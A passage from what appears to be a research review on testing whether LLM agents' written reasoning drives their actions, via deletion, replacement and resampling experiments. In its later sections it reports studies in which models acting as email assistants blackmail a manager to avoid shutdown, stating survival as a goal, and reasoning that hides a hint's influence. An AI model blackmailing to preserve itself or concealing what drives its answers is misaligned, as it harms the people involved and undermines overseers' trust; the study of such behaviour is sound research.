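A test with 20 or even 200 draws per arm would not detect a shift of 0.02. But over the 60 turns of the bug fix, the limit is $1 - 0.98^{60}$, or about 0.70. Deletions that seem to have no effect at any single turn could therefore change most runs, though the actual difference may be far below the limit.

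Ordinary variation between runs could explain part of the pattern in the table. On a different set of 40 tasks, the selective method increased token use by 6.9% instead of reducing it. Running the unchanged agent again on the same 80 tasks would show how much of a 50% saving could arise without any deletion.

### Whether the conclusion exists anywhere else

Wang and colleagues suggest that old reasoning matters most while it is the only record of a plan or conclusion. They examined 265 points in runs of 31 tasks. At 52 of these points, the reasoning contained something the agent had worked out but not yet put into code, a file or a tool call. The agent later worked something out again, reasoned further or replanned after 67.3% of these 52 points and 36.2% of the others. Within the same task, the difference was 19.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 37.1. This is only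 a correlation, since an agent in the middle of a hard part of a task is likely both to have conclusions it hasn't recorded elsewhere and to keep thinking.

Their tests from saved points are more direct. In an office task, the agent scored 0.872 with all its old reasoning and the same with only the most recent reasoning. The score fell to 0.760 when they deleted only the most recent reasoning, and to 0.675 when they deleted everything. In another test, the score stayed at 0.759 when they cleared the agent's reasoning after it had written the relevant code to disk. These tests cover very few situations, but they suggest which reasoning a developer could safely delete. Once the agent has edited the cache file, the edit records the decision to work on the cache. But a conclusion such as "the parser is fine, I have checked every branch" may not be recorded in any file, and an agent that loses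 it may check the parser again.

Games may be an extreme case of this, because a player's guesses about the rules and plans for the next moves often exist only in its reasoning. In *Reason to Play* (2026), eight models played several games with either their reasoning from earlier steps in the prompt or only their past observations and actions. Without the earlier reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 18% of levels instead of 65%, and Qwen3.5-397B solved 19% instead of 55%. The paper's ranges (11% to 65% with the reasoning, 13% to 31% without) imply that the weakest model did slightly better without it, although the paper describes the collapse as uniform across models.

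The effect is usually smaller when tool results contain most of what the agent needs. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping old reasoning improved the scores of Qwen3 models by about 2% to 5% on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) reports that software agents generally stayed effective when their reasoning was deleted, but not when individual tokens were deleted from tool output. With half the tokens in its tool output deleted, one agent got stuck in loops in 67 runs, compared with two to five runs when nothing was deleted. Deleting reasoning and deleting tool output removed different numbers of tokens, so comparing their effects isn't quite fair.

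The effect of deletion probably also depends on how the model was trained. MiniMax designed its M2 models to carry all earlier reasoning forward (*The MiniMax-M2 Series*, 2026), whereas Qwen3's standard prompt format removes it. Deleting old reasoning therefore gives an M2 model an unfamiliar input, while a Qwen3 model normally works without that reasoning. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026), a study of multi-turn tool use with Qwen3 models of several sizes, also attributes differences in the effect of deletion to the model. Results for one model therefore don't reliably predict results for another, even on the same task.

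### Finding the turns where an agent can skip reasoning

Cheng and colleagues wanted to know how long a piece of reasoning remains useful. They took successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B in two simulated environments, one for science experiments and one for online shopping. They chose a turn and deleted only the reasoning written after it. At each later turn $j$, they had the model act without reasoning $K = 4$ times and calculated how often it reproduced the original action $a_j^*$:

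$$\text{Rec}_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{a}_j^{(k)} \simeq a_j^*\right].$$

This is the recovery rate. The symbol $\simeq$ means that the two actions have the same standard form, and the bracket equals 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. Some reasoning supported only the next action, and some was enough for several turns. The test combines both kinds of deletion: the agent loses its reasoning at turn $j$ and any it wrote since the chosen turn, so a low recovery rate doesn't show which loss mattered.

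Their cheaper substitute for these repeated draws is the drop in the original action's average log-probability per token. For an action with $M$ tokens and a prompt $h$, that average is

$$\ell(a^* \mid h) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log \pi(a_m^* \mid h, a_{<m}^*).$$

The drop at turn $j$ is the average with all the reasoning in place minus the average after the deletions:

$$\text{drop}_j = \ell(a_j^* \mid \text{all reasoning kept}) - \ell(a_j^* \mid \text{later reasoning deleted}).$$

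Their training method, RACE, uses this drop to decide which reasoning to delete from a completed run. Starting at turn 2, it removes the reasoning from one turn and recalculates the probabilities of that turn's action and all later ones. If none of them drops by more than a fixed threshold, RACE keeps the deletion and tests the next turn without that reasoning.

Testing the turns cumulatively, with earlier deletions left in place, can catch reasoning that separate tests would miss. Suppose the agent writes at turn 14 that the fault is in the cache and repeats this at turn 15. Deleting either note alone may change nothing, because the other is still there, so separate tests would label both decorative. RACE could delete the note at turn 14 but would then keep the one at turn 15, because deleting both would change what the agent does.

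Averaging over tokens creates a different problem, because it can hide a large change in a single token. Suppose the command to open the cache file has 20 tokens, and only the one naming the file depends on the reasoning. If deletion reduces that token's probability from 85% to 10%, its log-probability drops by 2.14, but the average drop is only 0.11. In a four-token command, the same change would give an average drop of 0.54. A threshold that works for short commands could therefore miss a reversed decision in a long one. An experimenter who cares about the choice of file should separately score the tokens that name it.

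Cheng and colleagues used the resulting runs to train Qwen3.5-9B to skip reasoning where it seemed unnecessary. Across four benchmarks, the trained model wrote 32% to 80% fewer reasoning tokens than a model trained without this method, and its success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points lower. It skipped reasoning on 70% of turns in the science environment but only 6% when answering questions with a search engine. Training may have taught the model to make choices directly that it previously had to work out in writing, so the original model may have needed some of the reasoning that the trained model skipped.

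### What else changes along with the reasoning

An agent that doesn't reason also does less computation before it acts, so a difference between the two arms could come from the lost computing time rather than from the loss of any particular thought. Moghe and Chin (2026) had this problem in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, which used a benchmark of grid puzzles. They ran DeepSeek V3.2 with its built-in reasoning off. Several agents described the patterns they saw, and others then wrote programs to solve the puzzle. The program-writing agents had a "think" tool, which only let them write private notes.

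Removing that tool lowered the share of 400 puzzles solved within two attempts from 57.50% to 51.75% and cut the cost by 32%. The 95% confidence interval for the loss was 2.5 to 9.0 percentage points, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. Moghe and Chin point out that the tool's benefit could come from the extra tokens, a private place to write, or both. The comparison probably understates the value of written reasoning, because the agents without the tool could still explain themselves in a field of another tool, and the agents that looked for patterns kept their own scratchpads.

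To separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of the extra computation, the experimenter has to replace the reasoning with something of the same length. When Mouseli and Moayedi replaced it with filler text, the benefit disappeared.

Sometimes an experimenter can't completely remove the current turn's reasoning. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared high and low reasoning settings for Gemini 3.1 Pro because the service doesn't allow reasoning to be turned off. At the low setting, the model still wrote about 198 tokens of reasoning per step, which is more than enough to decide which file to open.

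Deleting old reasoning can also change how much the model reasons at the current turn. Mouseli and Moayedi ran Qwen3-8B in a plain-text format as well as its usual chat format. When the plain-text history showed only commands, the model wrote fewer than 20 characters of reasoning on 87% of turns, compared with 13% when the history included its earlier reasoning. It apparently copied the style of the history. The violation rate was 17.7% with the old reasoning deleted and 7.6% with it kept. Because the agent without its old reasoning had stopped reasoning on most turns, $\Delta_{\text{ret}}$ in this format mainly measured the effect of current reasoning rather than the benefit of memory. Experiments that delete old reasoning should therefore also measure how much the agent still writes.

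Even when reasoning in the current turn helps, the agent may be using it to rediscover the same general advice in every run. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off, with reasoning on, and with reasoning off but about a page of rules in the prompt. Another model had written the rules after studying logs of earlier runs. On simulated household tasks, the agent succeeded 56.7% of the time without reasoning or rules, 71.3% with reasoning and 83.3% with the rules. On spreadsheet tasks, the figures were 39.3%, 61.3% and 51.3%, so the rules recovered just over half of the gain from reasoning.

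Singh and colleagues infer that the agent uses much of its reasoning to work out reusable policy again, such as which check to run next, and that the rest probably deals with the particular case. This is plausible, but the rules may also have included advice the agent would never have worked out itself. The results with reasoning came from an earlier study, and those for spreadsheets used a different harness.

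### The same result by a different route

An agent that loses its earlier reasoning can often write it again. In the eight-turn file-lock episodes, Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn when the prompt kept only its commands and about 3,600 when it kept everything, with nearly the same violation rates. In the test by Wang and colleagues where the code was already on disk, the agent got the same score after losing its reasoning but wrote two and a half times as much new reasoning. Some of the extra text may be repetition. In a separate file-lock test, Qwen3-8B reached its limit of 6,000 reasoning tokens in 112 of 400 decisions when it had only its commands, compared with 5 when it had everything. Most of the texts that reached the limit ended by repeating a passage.

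If the agent can work something out again, deleting its original reasoning will have little effect on its actions, even if it used that reasoning before. The experimenter can test whether old reasoning had any influence by comparing prompts with and without it while current reasoning is off. In the file-lock task with current reasoning off, old reasoning reduced Qwen3-8B's violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100 decisions, so it affected the agent's choices when the agent could not replace it. With current reasoning on, the reduction was only from 0.5 to 0. With it off, deleting only the private reasoning raised the rate from 1.25 to just 1.50, so almost all of the benefit came from the visible replies. Deleting the private text removes very little if a reply such as "beta.log is locked, so I will leave it" remains.

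Agents can also get similar scores by behaving quite differently. In 400 saved file-lock decisions, Qwen3.5-9B broke the rule 5 times when it had its old reasoning but couldn't reason now, and 4 times when it could reason now but had only its old commands. But it safely moved only 24 log files in the first condition, compared with 67 in the second, so in the first it avoided breaking the rule partly by doing less of the task.

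Deleting tool output can have the same kind of hidden effect. Wang and colleagues hid an error message that the agent had already seen. The agent then ran another command and got the same error in all nine trials, whereas it went straight to editing the code in all nine trials where the message stayed visible. A test of the finished program might not detect the extra command. Similarly, if deleting the cache sentence makes the agent reread the parser for five turns before fixing the same bug, the outcome is unchanged but the agent has done five extra turns of work. Recording the sequence of action classes, the number of turns and the amount of new reasoning alongside the score would show this extra work.

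## Replacing the reasoning with different text

Filler of equal length is one of several texts an experimenter can put in place of the turn-14 reasoning before letting the agent act. Each kind of replacement keeps something different:

| Replacement at turn 14 | What the agent still has | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A row of dots as long as the original | Extra tokens to process before acting | All the content |
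| A correct summary of what the tests showed | The facts | The steps from the facts to a choice |
| Reasoning from a run in which the parser was at fault | A complete argument with a conclusion | The fit with its own situation |
| The original with one mistake inserted | Most of the argument | One correct step |

If the agent opens the cache file as often when dots replace its reasoning, the content of the reasoning didn't affect that choice. If it opens the file as often with the summary, it needed the facts but not the steps used to derive them. If it opens the parser after reading the borrowed argument, it follows the text even against the evidence in its prompt. Inserting a mistake tests whether the agent notices and corrects it.

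Replacing the reasoning with dots is an imperfect control for computation. A model can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step, but it can't do this with a row of dots. If dots don't help, then length alone doesn't help, but the agent may still have needed to work through the steps in writing.

### Filler and a correct summary in the file-lock task

Mouseli and Moayedi tried the first three replacements in their file-lock task, where the agent may move only unlocked log files and has to work out the current locks from its history. They completed the same 400 saved prompts per model with different text before the command. The table shows how many attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one:

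| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| As many dots as the agent's own reasoning had tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The agent's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

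The dots made no clear difference. Reasoning from another episode was fluent and concerned the same task, but it described different locks and didn't make attempts any safer. These two results are good evidence that the agent benefited from the content of its reasoning about the current episode's history.

The correct table lowered the share of attempts that broke the rule, but Qwen3-8B broke the rule more often in total, 32 times instead of 21. With the table in its prompt, the agent checked locks far less (18 times instead of 155) and issued almost twice as many move commands. It had good reason to check less, but it often moved files that the table listed as locked. Having the lock information was therefore not enough to prevent violations, which again suggests that reasoning also helps the agent apply the rule.

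Another test supports this explanation. Mouseli and Moayedi turned off the agent's current reasoning and kept only certain sentences from its earlier visible replies. In 400 decisions, Qwen3.5-9B broke the rule 39 times with no replies in the prompt. With only the sentences that stated a lock, it broke the rule 24 times, hardly fewer than the 26 times with the word "Noted." repeated to the same length as the replies. With only the sentences that mentioned both a lock and an action, such as moving or checking the file, it broke the rule 8 times. Qwen3-8B showed a smaller and less certain difference.

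The table may understate what a good summary can do. The experimenters placed the summary after an empty reasoning block, where the model normally writes its reply, and the summary contained no conclusion about what to do. For the bug fix, an experimenter should separately test a summary that gives only the findings ("the parser passes its tests and the cache returns old values") and one that gives the next step ("so I should open the cache file").

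### Reasoning written for a slightly different history

Reasoning from another episode differs from the agent's own in many ways at once. For a cleaner test, Mouseli and Moayedi built pairs of histories that were identical except that the first message listed one log file as locked in one and unlocked in the other. Nothing later in the history mentioned that lock. The model wrote reasoning for each version, and the experimenters then completed both histories with both texts. Qwen3-8B moved the file in this many of the 114 pairs:

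| Reasoning before the command | History says locked | History says unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 18 |
| Written for this history | 0 | 45 |
| Written for the other history | 43 | At most 2 |

The agent moved the locked file in 43 pairs when given reasoning written for the unlocked version, almost as often as when the file really was unlocked (45). Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104 pairs, the same number as with an unlocked file. The history still slightly affected the probability of the move command, but it rarely changed the choice.

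The result was less uniform when the background job had switched the file's lock once, so that the agent had to work out the current value. Qwen3-8B again followed the borrowed reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, but Qwen3.5-9B did so in only 12 of 303. Reasoning still affected what Qwen3.5-9B did, since its own reasoning had cut moves of the locked file from 98 to 7. However, with its own reasoning it also moved the unlocked file in only 12 pairs. A swap is informative only if the two texts lead to different actions in their original places. Here they led to nearly the same action, so exchanging them could not change much.

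Mouseli and Moayedi also tried a much smaller edit, reversing just the explicit statements in the agent's reasoning about whether the file was locked. This changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair across both models. In one case, the edited reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still ended with a plan not to touch it, and the agent left it alone. The agent seems to have acted on the plan rather than on the lock status the plan was supposed to be based on.

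Small edits can make reasoning look less important than it is. Suppose an experimenter changes a sentence in turn 14 to "the fault is in the parser, not the cache" but leaves a later line, "I'll open the cache file now". The agent will probably open the cache file. This shows little about whether the agent needed the original sentence to form that plan, because the later line already states it. A better test would delete everything after the changed sentence and let the agent write the rest.

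### Borrowed reasoning in the maze

Okcu and colleagues made a similar swap with gpt-oss-20b in their text maze. For 396 pairs of decisions that had ended in different moves, they combined the prompt from one with the reasoning from the other. They cut the borrowed reasoning about 10%, 50% or 90% of the way through and forced the agent to choose a move immediately. With the cut at 90%, the agent chose the move that went with the borrowed reasoning in 68.9% of cases, compared with 98.5% in control pairs where the prompt and the reasoning agreed. The agent therefore usually followed the borrowed reasoning, but its actual position in the maze still had a considerable effect.

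The results for the early cuts are harder to interpret. With only a tenth of the borrowed reasoning, the agent gave the borrowed move an average probability of about 0.6 or more. In ordinary decisions, the move the agent eventually made averaged only 0.35 at that stage. Borrowed reasoning is unlikely to be more persuasive than the agent's own, so the effect probably depends partly on which decisions the researchers paired. For instance, the agent favours moving right before it reasons. If many of the borrowed texts ended in a move to the right, that bias alone would make the agent seem to follow them.

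In a second experiment, Okcu and colleagues added one sentence to the agent's own reasoning. It began with "Wait, I should double-check this" and then named the agent's second choice as the correct move. When the agent's eventual move had a probability below 0.7, the forced choice switched to the named move every time. When that probability was at least 0.95, the choice still switched in 62.5% of cases. A similar sentence that named no move changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

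These effects are very large for one sentence, but the agent had to choose a move immediately after it, without a chance to check the maze again. The experiment shows that the agent tends to choose the last move endorsed in its reasoning. If it had continued reasoning, it might have corrected some of the false claims.

Editing the agent's activations had a much weaker effect. Small adjustments did no better than random ones. Okcu and colleagues also replaced all the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens at one layer with those from another decision, and the agent switched to that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases.

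The comparison mainly shows that written reasoning is currently easier to manipulate than the model's internal state. It doesn't show that the agent's action depends more on the text than on that state, because text can affect the action only through the state. Replacing the text is also a much larger intervention. It changes hundreds of tokens and everything the model computes from them, whereas the activation edit changed up to 12 tokens at one layer and left the original reasoning in the prompt. Okcu and colleagues caution that the edited activations may still matter to the action.

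### Inserting a contradiction

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first step of an agent's reasoning to test whether the inserted error changed its answer. The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to answer questions about general knowledge, science and mathematics. After the reversal, it wrote new reasoning from that step onward and answered again. Another model scored how similar the two answers were, and an answer that stayed nearly the same despite a strong contradiction counted as a violation. Violation rates were 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics.

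In one example, the agent had to start from the premise that humans are not causing global warming, but it gave practically the same answer as before. Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning was a justification added after the fact and that the model was relying on what it had learned in training.

This is plausible for well-known facts, and the gap between factual questions and mathematics matches the 2023 tests by Lanham and colleagues. However, the violation rate doesn't distinguish between an agent that ignored the false premise and one that noticed the contradiction in a later step and corrected it. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often made such corrections. An agent that writes "that premise is wrong" and returns to the right answer has read its reasoning and responded to it. The correction may even be why the answer stayed the same, in which case the later reasoning affected the answer.

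An experimenter can distinguish these cases by asking the agent for an answer twice, once immediately after the error and once after it finishes reasoning. If the first answer is wrong and the second is right, that indicates the agent corrected the error in its written reasoning. If both are right, the agent probably didn't depend on the altered step.

The numbers also need checking before anyone relies on them. The paper describes a set of 500 questions but later refers to an audit of 30 pieces of reasoning, 76.7% of which were violations. The three category rates cannot all come from those 30, because the smallest groups that could produce 92%, 96% and 20% add up to 40. Each question also called for a single final answer, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that receives new test output after a mistaken thought. A coding agent that wrongly blames the parser for a bug may discover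 the mistake from the next test output even if it reasons poorly.

### The same mistake attributed to someone else

Whether an agent corrects an inserted error also depends on where the error appears to come from. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put wrong claims such as "5 × 16 = 96" into models' reasoning and kept the tasks on which the model failed to correct them. In one arm, they then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the others, they made the same request but also repeated the claim verbatim as a user message, a calculator output or an entry in the agent's memory.

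The experimenters tested 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 tasks in each. In 10 of them, at least one of these changes significantly increased how often the model explicitly called the claim wrong. The significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim 16.7% of the time when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning and 70.0% when the experimenters repeated it as a memory.

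Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, which could explain the result by itself. To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning, and the correction rate rose by only 6.7 points. The use of a system message doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. When they put the claim in a system message with a nonsense label instead of "memory", the model rejected it 30.0% of the time, slightly less often than when they simply put it in brackets (33.3%). The word "memory" apparently accounted for much of the effect.

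Explicit correction is also a poor guide to whether the mistake affected the outcome. When the claim appeared only in Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning, the model got the final answer right 76.7% of the time, usually by recalculating the problem without mentioning the earlier error. Searching an agent's reasoning for admissions of error would miss most of these repairs. With the memory label, 80.0% of Qwen's answers were right. For Llama-3.3-70B, the memory label raised explicit corrections from 0% to 86.7%, while correct final answers fell from 70.0% to 56.7%, a drop that could be due to chance.

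Small changes in the instructions can matter as much as the label. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim from its memory 3.3% of the time, but 70% of the time when the instructions included an extra sentence saying to treat the memory as true. Reasoning models may be less sensitive to the label. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1 corrected the claim every time, wherever the claim appeared. gpt-oss-20b corrected it 76.7% of the time even when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning.

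In the bug-fix example, the replacement therefore has to go where the original reasoning was. If an experimenter puts "the fault is in the parser" in a user message instead, the test measures how much the agent trusts the user. Moving the original sentence about the cache from the private reasoning to a visible note could also change its effect, even if the wording stays the same.

### Text the model would not have written

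The main objection to all these replacements is that the agent may treat text it didn't write differently from its own reasoning. Text is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. If a model ignores or corrects an off-policy sentence, an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use its own reasoning.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this by inserting both kinds of sentence. In one scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the manager in charge is having an affair. The researchers took runs that ended in blackmail and inserted sentences that might discourage it, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They also used a related whistleblowing scenario and mathematics problems.

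Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from a different model or from another run of the same model. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model continue repeatedly from the chosen point and selected continuations with the intended meaning. They then compared the 128 characters before the insertion with the 128 after it. The table shows how often the model carried on as if the sentence weren't there, and how often it changed its plan:

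| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect / new plan | Whistleblowing: no effect / new plan | Mathematics: no effect / new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

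In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences 11.4% of the time and foreign ones 24.5% to 27.6% of the time. This supports the objection, but resampled sentences changed the plan only slightly more often. Most of the difference arose because the model more often acknowledged a resampled sentence and then continued with its original plan. The effects on the final outcome differed more, with foreign sentences generally having little effect on how often the model chose blackmail or whistleblowing, while some resampled ones eliminated the behaviour.

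On mathematics problems, the local pattern was partly reversed. The model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest this is because a mathematical correction depends less on its context. The result means experimenters can't assume that text the model didn't write always has a weaker effect.

Resampled sentences are also more likely than the researchers' insertions to fit what comes before, such as "However, that's speculative" after a speculative idea. In one example, the model noted that only the manager could start the shutdown, and the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The model went on to discuss the manager's keycard. The inserted sentence gave it no specific reason for doubt, so it is hard to see what else it should have done. Part of the advantage of resampled sentences may come from their relevance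 rather than from the model having written them.

The handwritten sentence in the maze, by contrast, named a specific move, and the agent usually followed it. The agent had to choose immediately in that experiment, while Macar and colleagues let the model continue. Off-policy text can therefore bias a test in either direction. The test will tend to understate the effect of reasoning when the inserted text is vague enough for the model to pass over, and to overstate it when the text gives a specific instruction just before a forced choice.

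Choosing sentences that the model didn't write but assigns high probability to doesn't fully solve the problem. Macar and colleagues also had an agent write sentences with access to the model's token probabilities, and these still had less effect than sentences resampled from the model.

### What a successful swap can show

The file-lock swaps are less open to this objection than handwritten sentences, because the same model wrote the borrowed reasoning for a history that differed by one word. The swaps also had large effects, so they are good evidence that written reasoning can determine an agent's action, even one that breaks the rules and contradicts the history.

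Swaps don't show how often the agent's ordinary reasoning changes what it does. A swap inserts some other reasoning $r'$ and measures $\pi(a \mid x, r')$, whereas the fresh-reasoning distribution $P_{\text{fresh}}$ weights each text by how likely the model is to write it. If the model would almost never write $r'$, then $\pi(r' \mid x)$ is close to zero, and even a complete reversal of the action contributes almost nothing to $P_{\text{fresh}}$. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in the 114 pairs, so it would probably have rarely written the reasoning that made it do so in 43 pairs.

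Suppose the crash report at turn 13 points so clearly to the cache file that the agent opens that file in 97 of 100 runs without reasoning and in 98 of 100 with fresh reasoning (invented numbers). Borrowed reasoning that attributes the crash to the parser might still make the agent open the parser every time. That result would suggest that reasoning completely controls the action, although in ordinary runs it raises the rate of opening the cache file by only one percentage point.

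The other rows of the file-lock experiment's table contain evidence about ordinary reasoning. When the file was unlocked, the agent moved it in 18 pairs without reasoning and in 45 with its own reasoning, so its reasoning changed the action in at least 27 pairs. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the extra computation. To find out whether a particular sentence mattered, the experimenter has to compare it with other sentences the agent could plausibly have written at the same point.

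## Resampling the reasoning sentence by sentence

The model itself can generate those other sentences. An experimenter cuts the turn-14 reasoning just before "Wait, the fault is in the cache, not the parser" and has the model continue from there many times. Some continuations will make the same point in different words, and others will propose something else, perhaps rerunning a test. If the agent opens the cache file about as often after both kinds, the idea that the fault was in the cache made little difference to whether it opened the file.

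### How the comparison works

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed this method to find the sentences that matter most in mathematical reasoning. They test a sentence $S_i$ in four steps:

1. Keep everything before $S_i$ and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Each continuation starts with a new sentence $T_i$.
2. Keep everything up to and including $S_i$, and again let the model continue 100 times.
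3. From the first set, discard the continuations in which $T_i$ means nearly the same as $S_i$.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The second set for one sentence is also the first set for the next, so the method takes about 100 continuations per sentence, not 200. For the third step, a small language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a program calculates how similar the lists for two sentences are. Bogdan and colleagues treat two sentences as having the same meaning if the similarity is above 0.8.

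They measure the difference between the two sets with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P$ is the distribution of outcomes without the sentence and $Q$ the distribution with it, the divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

The KL divergence compares each outcome's probability without the sentence to its probability with it. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, taken over the outcomes that occur without the sentence. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

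Suppose the agent can only open the cache file or go back to the parser (the numbers are invented). With the sentence, it opens the cache file 85% of the time. When it starts with a different thought instead, it does so 50% of the time. The divergence is

$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.85} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.15} = -0.265 + 0.602 = 0.337.$$

Unlike total variation distance, which is 0.35 here, the KL divergence depends on the order of the distributions, and swapping them gives 0.27. The KL divergence also has no upper limit, and is infinite if some outcome occurs without the sentence but never with it.

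Discarding similar continuations can change the result a lot. Suppose 60 of the 100 continuations without the sentence blame the cache anyway, and 85% of those 60 lead to the cache file. If step 3 were skipped, the agent would open the file in 71% of the first set, and the divergence would be only 0.06. The smaller figure measures how much this sentence added to what the agent would probably have written, while the larger one measures how much the idea mattered compared with other ideas.

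### Why plans matter more than calculations

Bogdan and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on output from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Sentences that planned or expressed uncertainty, including by backtracking, affected the final answer more than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. A smaller model showed a similar pattern on the same problems.

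With forced answering, calculations had the largest effect instead. One problem, finding how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows why the methods disagree. The model first multiplied five digits by four to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. Sentence 13 was a plan to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which eventually gave the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forced answering missed the rise because the model had to answer before it had done the calculation.

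The same would apply to an agent that writes "I should check which component returns the old value first". If the experimenter forces an action right after this sentence, it may seem to have no effect, although it could determine what the agent discovers over the next ten sentences.

Resampling can also measure how a sentence affects later ones. On a problem about counting digits in page numbers, the model wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raised the probability of each of five later rechecking sentences by 0.25 to 0.32, but the model's final answer was still wrong.

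### When a removed idea comes back

The crash report that suggested the fault is in the cache is still in the prompt, so the agent may return to that idea in sentence 17 after the experimenter removes it from sentence 15, as can also happen with deleted reasoning. The comparison will then make the idea look unimportant.

Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience, which is roughly the number of times an experimenter has to remove its content before it stops coming back. They remove the sentence, let the model continue, and look for the closest match in the new text. If the match is similar enough, they remove it and let the model continue again from that point. Resilience alone doesn't show that a sentence matters, since a stock phrase could keep returning without affecting anything.

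They then calculate importance using only continuations from which the idea stays absent:

$$\text{importance++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $A'$ is the outcome without the sentence, $A$ is the outcome with it, and $\not\approx$ means "not similar in meaning to".

Selecting runs in which an idea never returns solves one problem but introduces a bias, because whether the idea returns depends partly on where the reasoning goes after the intervention. An agent that never mentions the cache again usually won't open the cache file, whatever effect sentence 15 had. The selection can therefore exaggerate the importance of a sentence, especially one that states a plan, because an agent that is going to carry out a plan usually writes it down at some point.

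### Stated self-preservation in the email agent

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to the email assistant that learns it will be shut down and that a manager is having an affair. For each of four open models, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled the sentences in the reasoning by their role, such as identifying leverage, forming a plan or expressing self-preservation ("My primary goal is survival").

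Self-preservation sentences were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four interventions. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If runs with and without these sentences differed only in how often the model blackmailed, and that rate was near 50%, those scores would mean a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan were more important. All the categories had looked about equally important under the simpler measure, which ignores whether a removed idea returns.

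The result for self-preservation is more convincing than the one for plans. Selecting runs in which an idea stays absent tends to raise that idea's measured importance, yet self-preservation still scored close to zero. The labelling rules also counted plans that stressed survival as self-preservation, which should have raised its score too. In a separate test, inserting self-preservation sentences hardly changed the blackmail rate.

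However, the values are suspiciously small. If the blackmail rate were near 50%, chance alone would make two sets of 100 continuations from identical distributions differ by about 0.01 on average. The outcome was therefore probably close to certain at most of these points, which would leave little room for any sentence to change it.

The result also doesn't show that the models had no drive to avoid shutdown. The emails announcing the shutdown stayed in the prompt, and a model could act to prevent it without writing that it wants to survive. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't consider it definitive. They argue that a model usually has to write out its goals to reason about a complex situation, so the small effect is some evidence against the motive. A more direct test would remove the shutdown from the emails and check whether the model still blackmails anyone. The experiment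 gives better evidence about the sentences expressing a wish to survive, which seem to have had little effect on what the models did in this scenario.

### A hint that never appears in the reasoning

Reasoning can also be influenced by something it never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They found 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose that answer. For each question, they picked a piece of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

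They then copied the first sentence of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Some rise was inevitable, since they had selected reasoning that ended in that answer. The rate usually climbed gradually, without a jump at any one sentence, which is the informative result.

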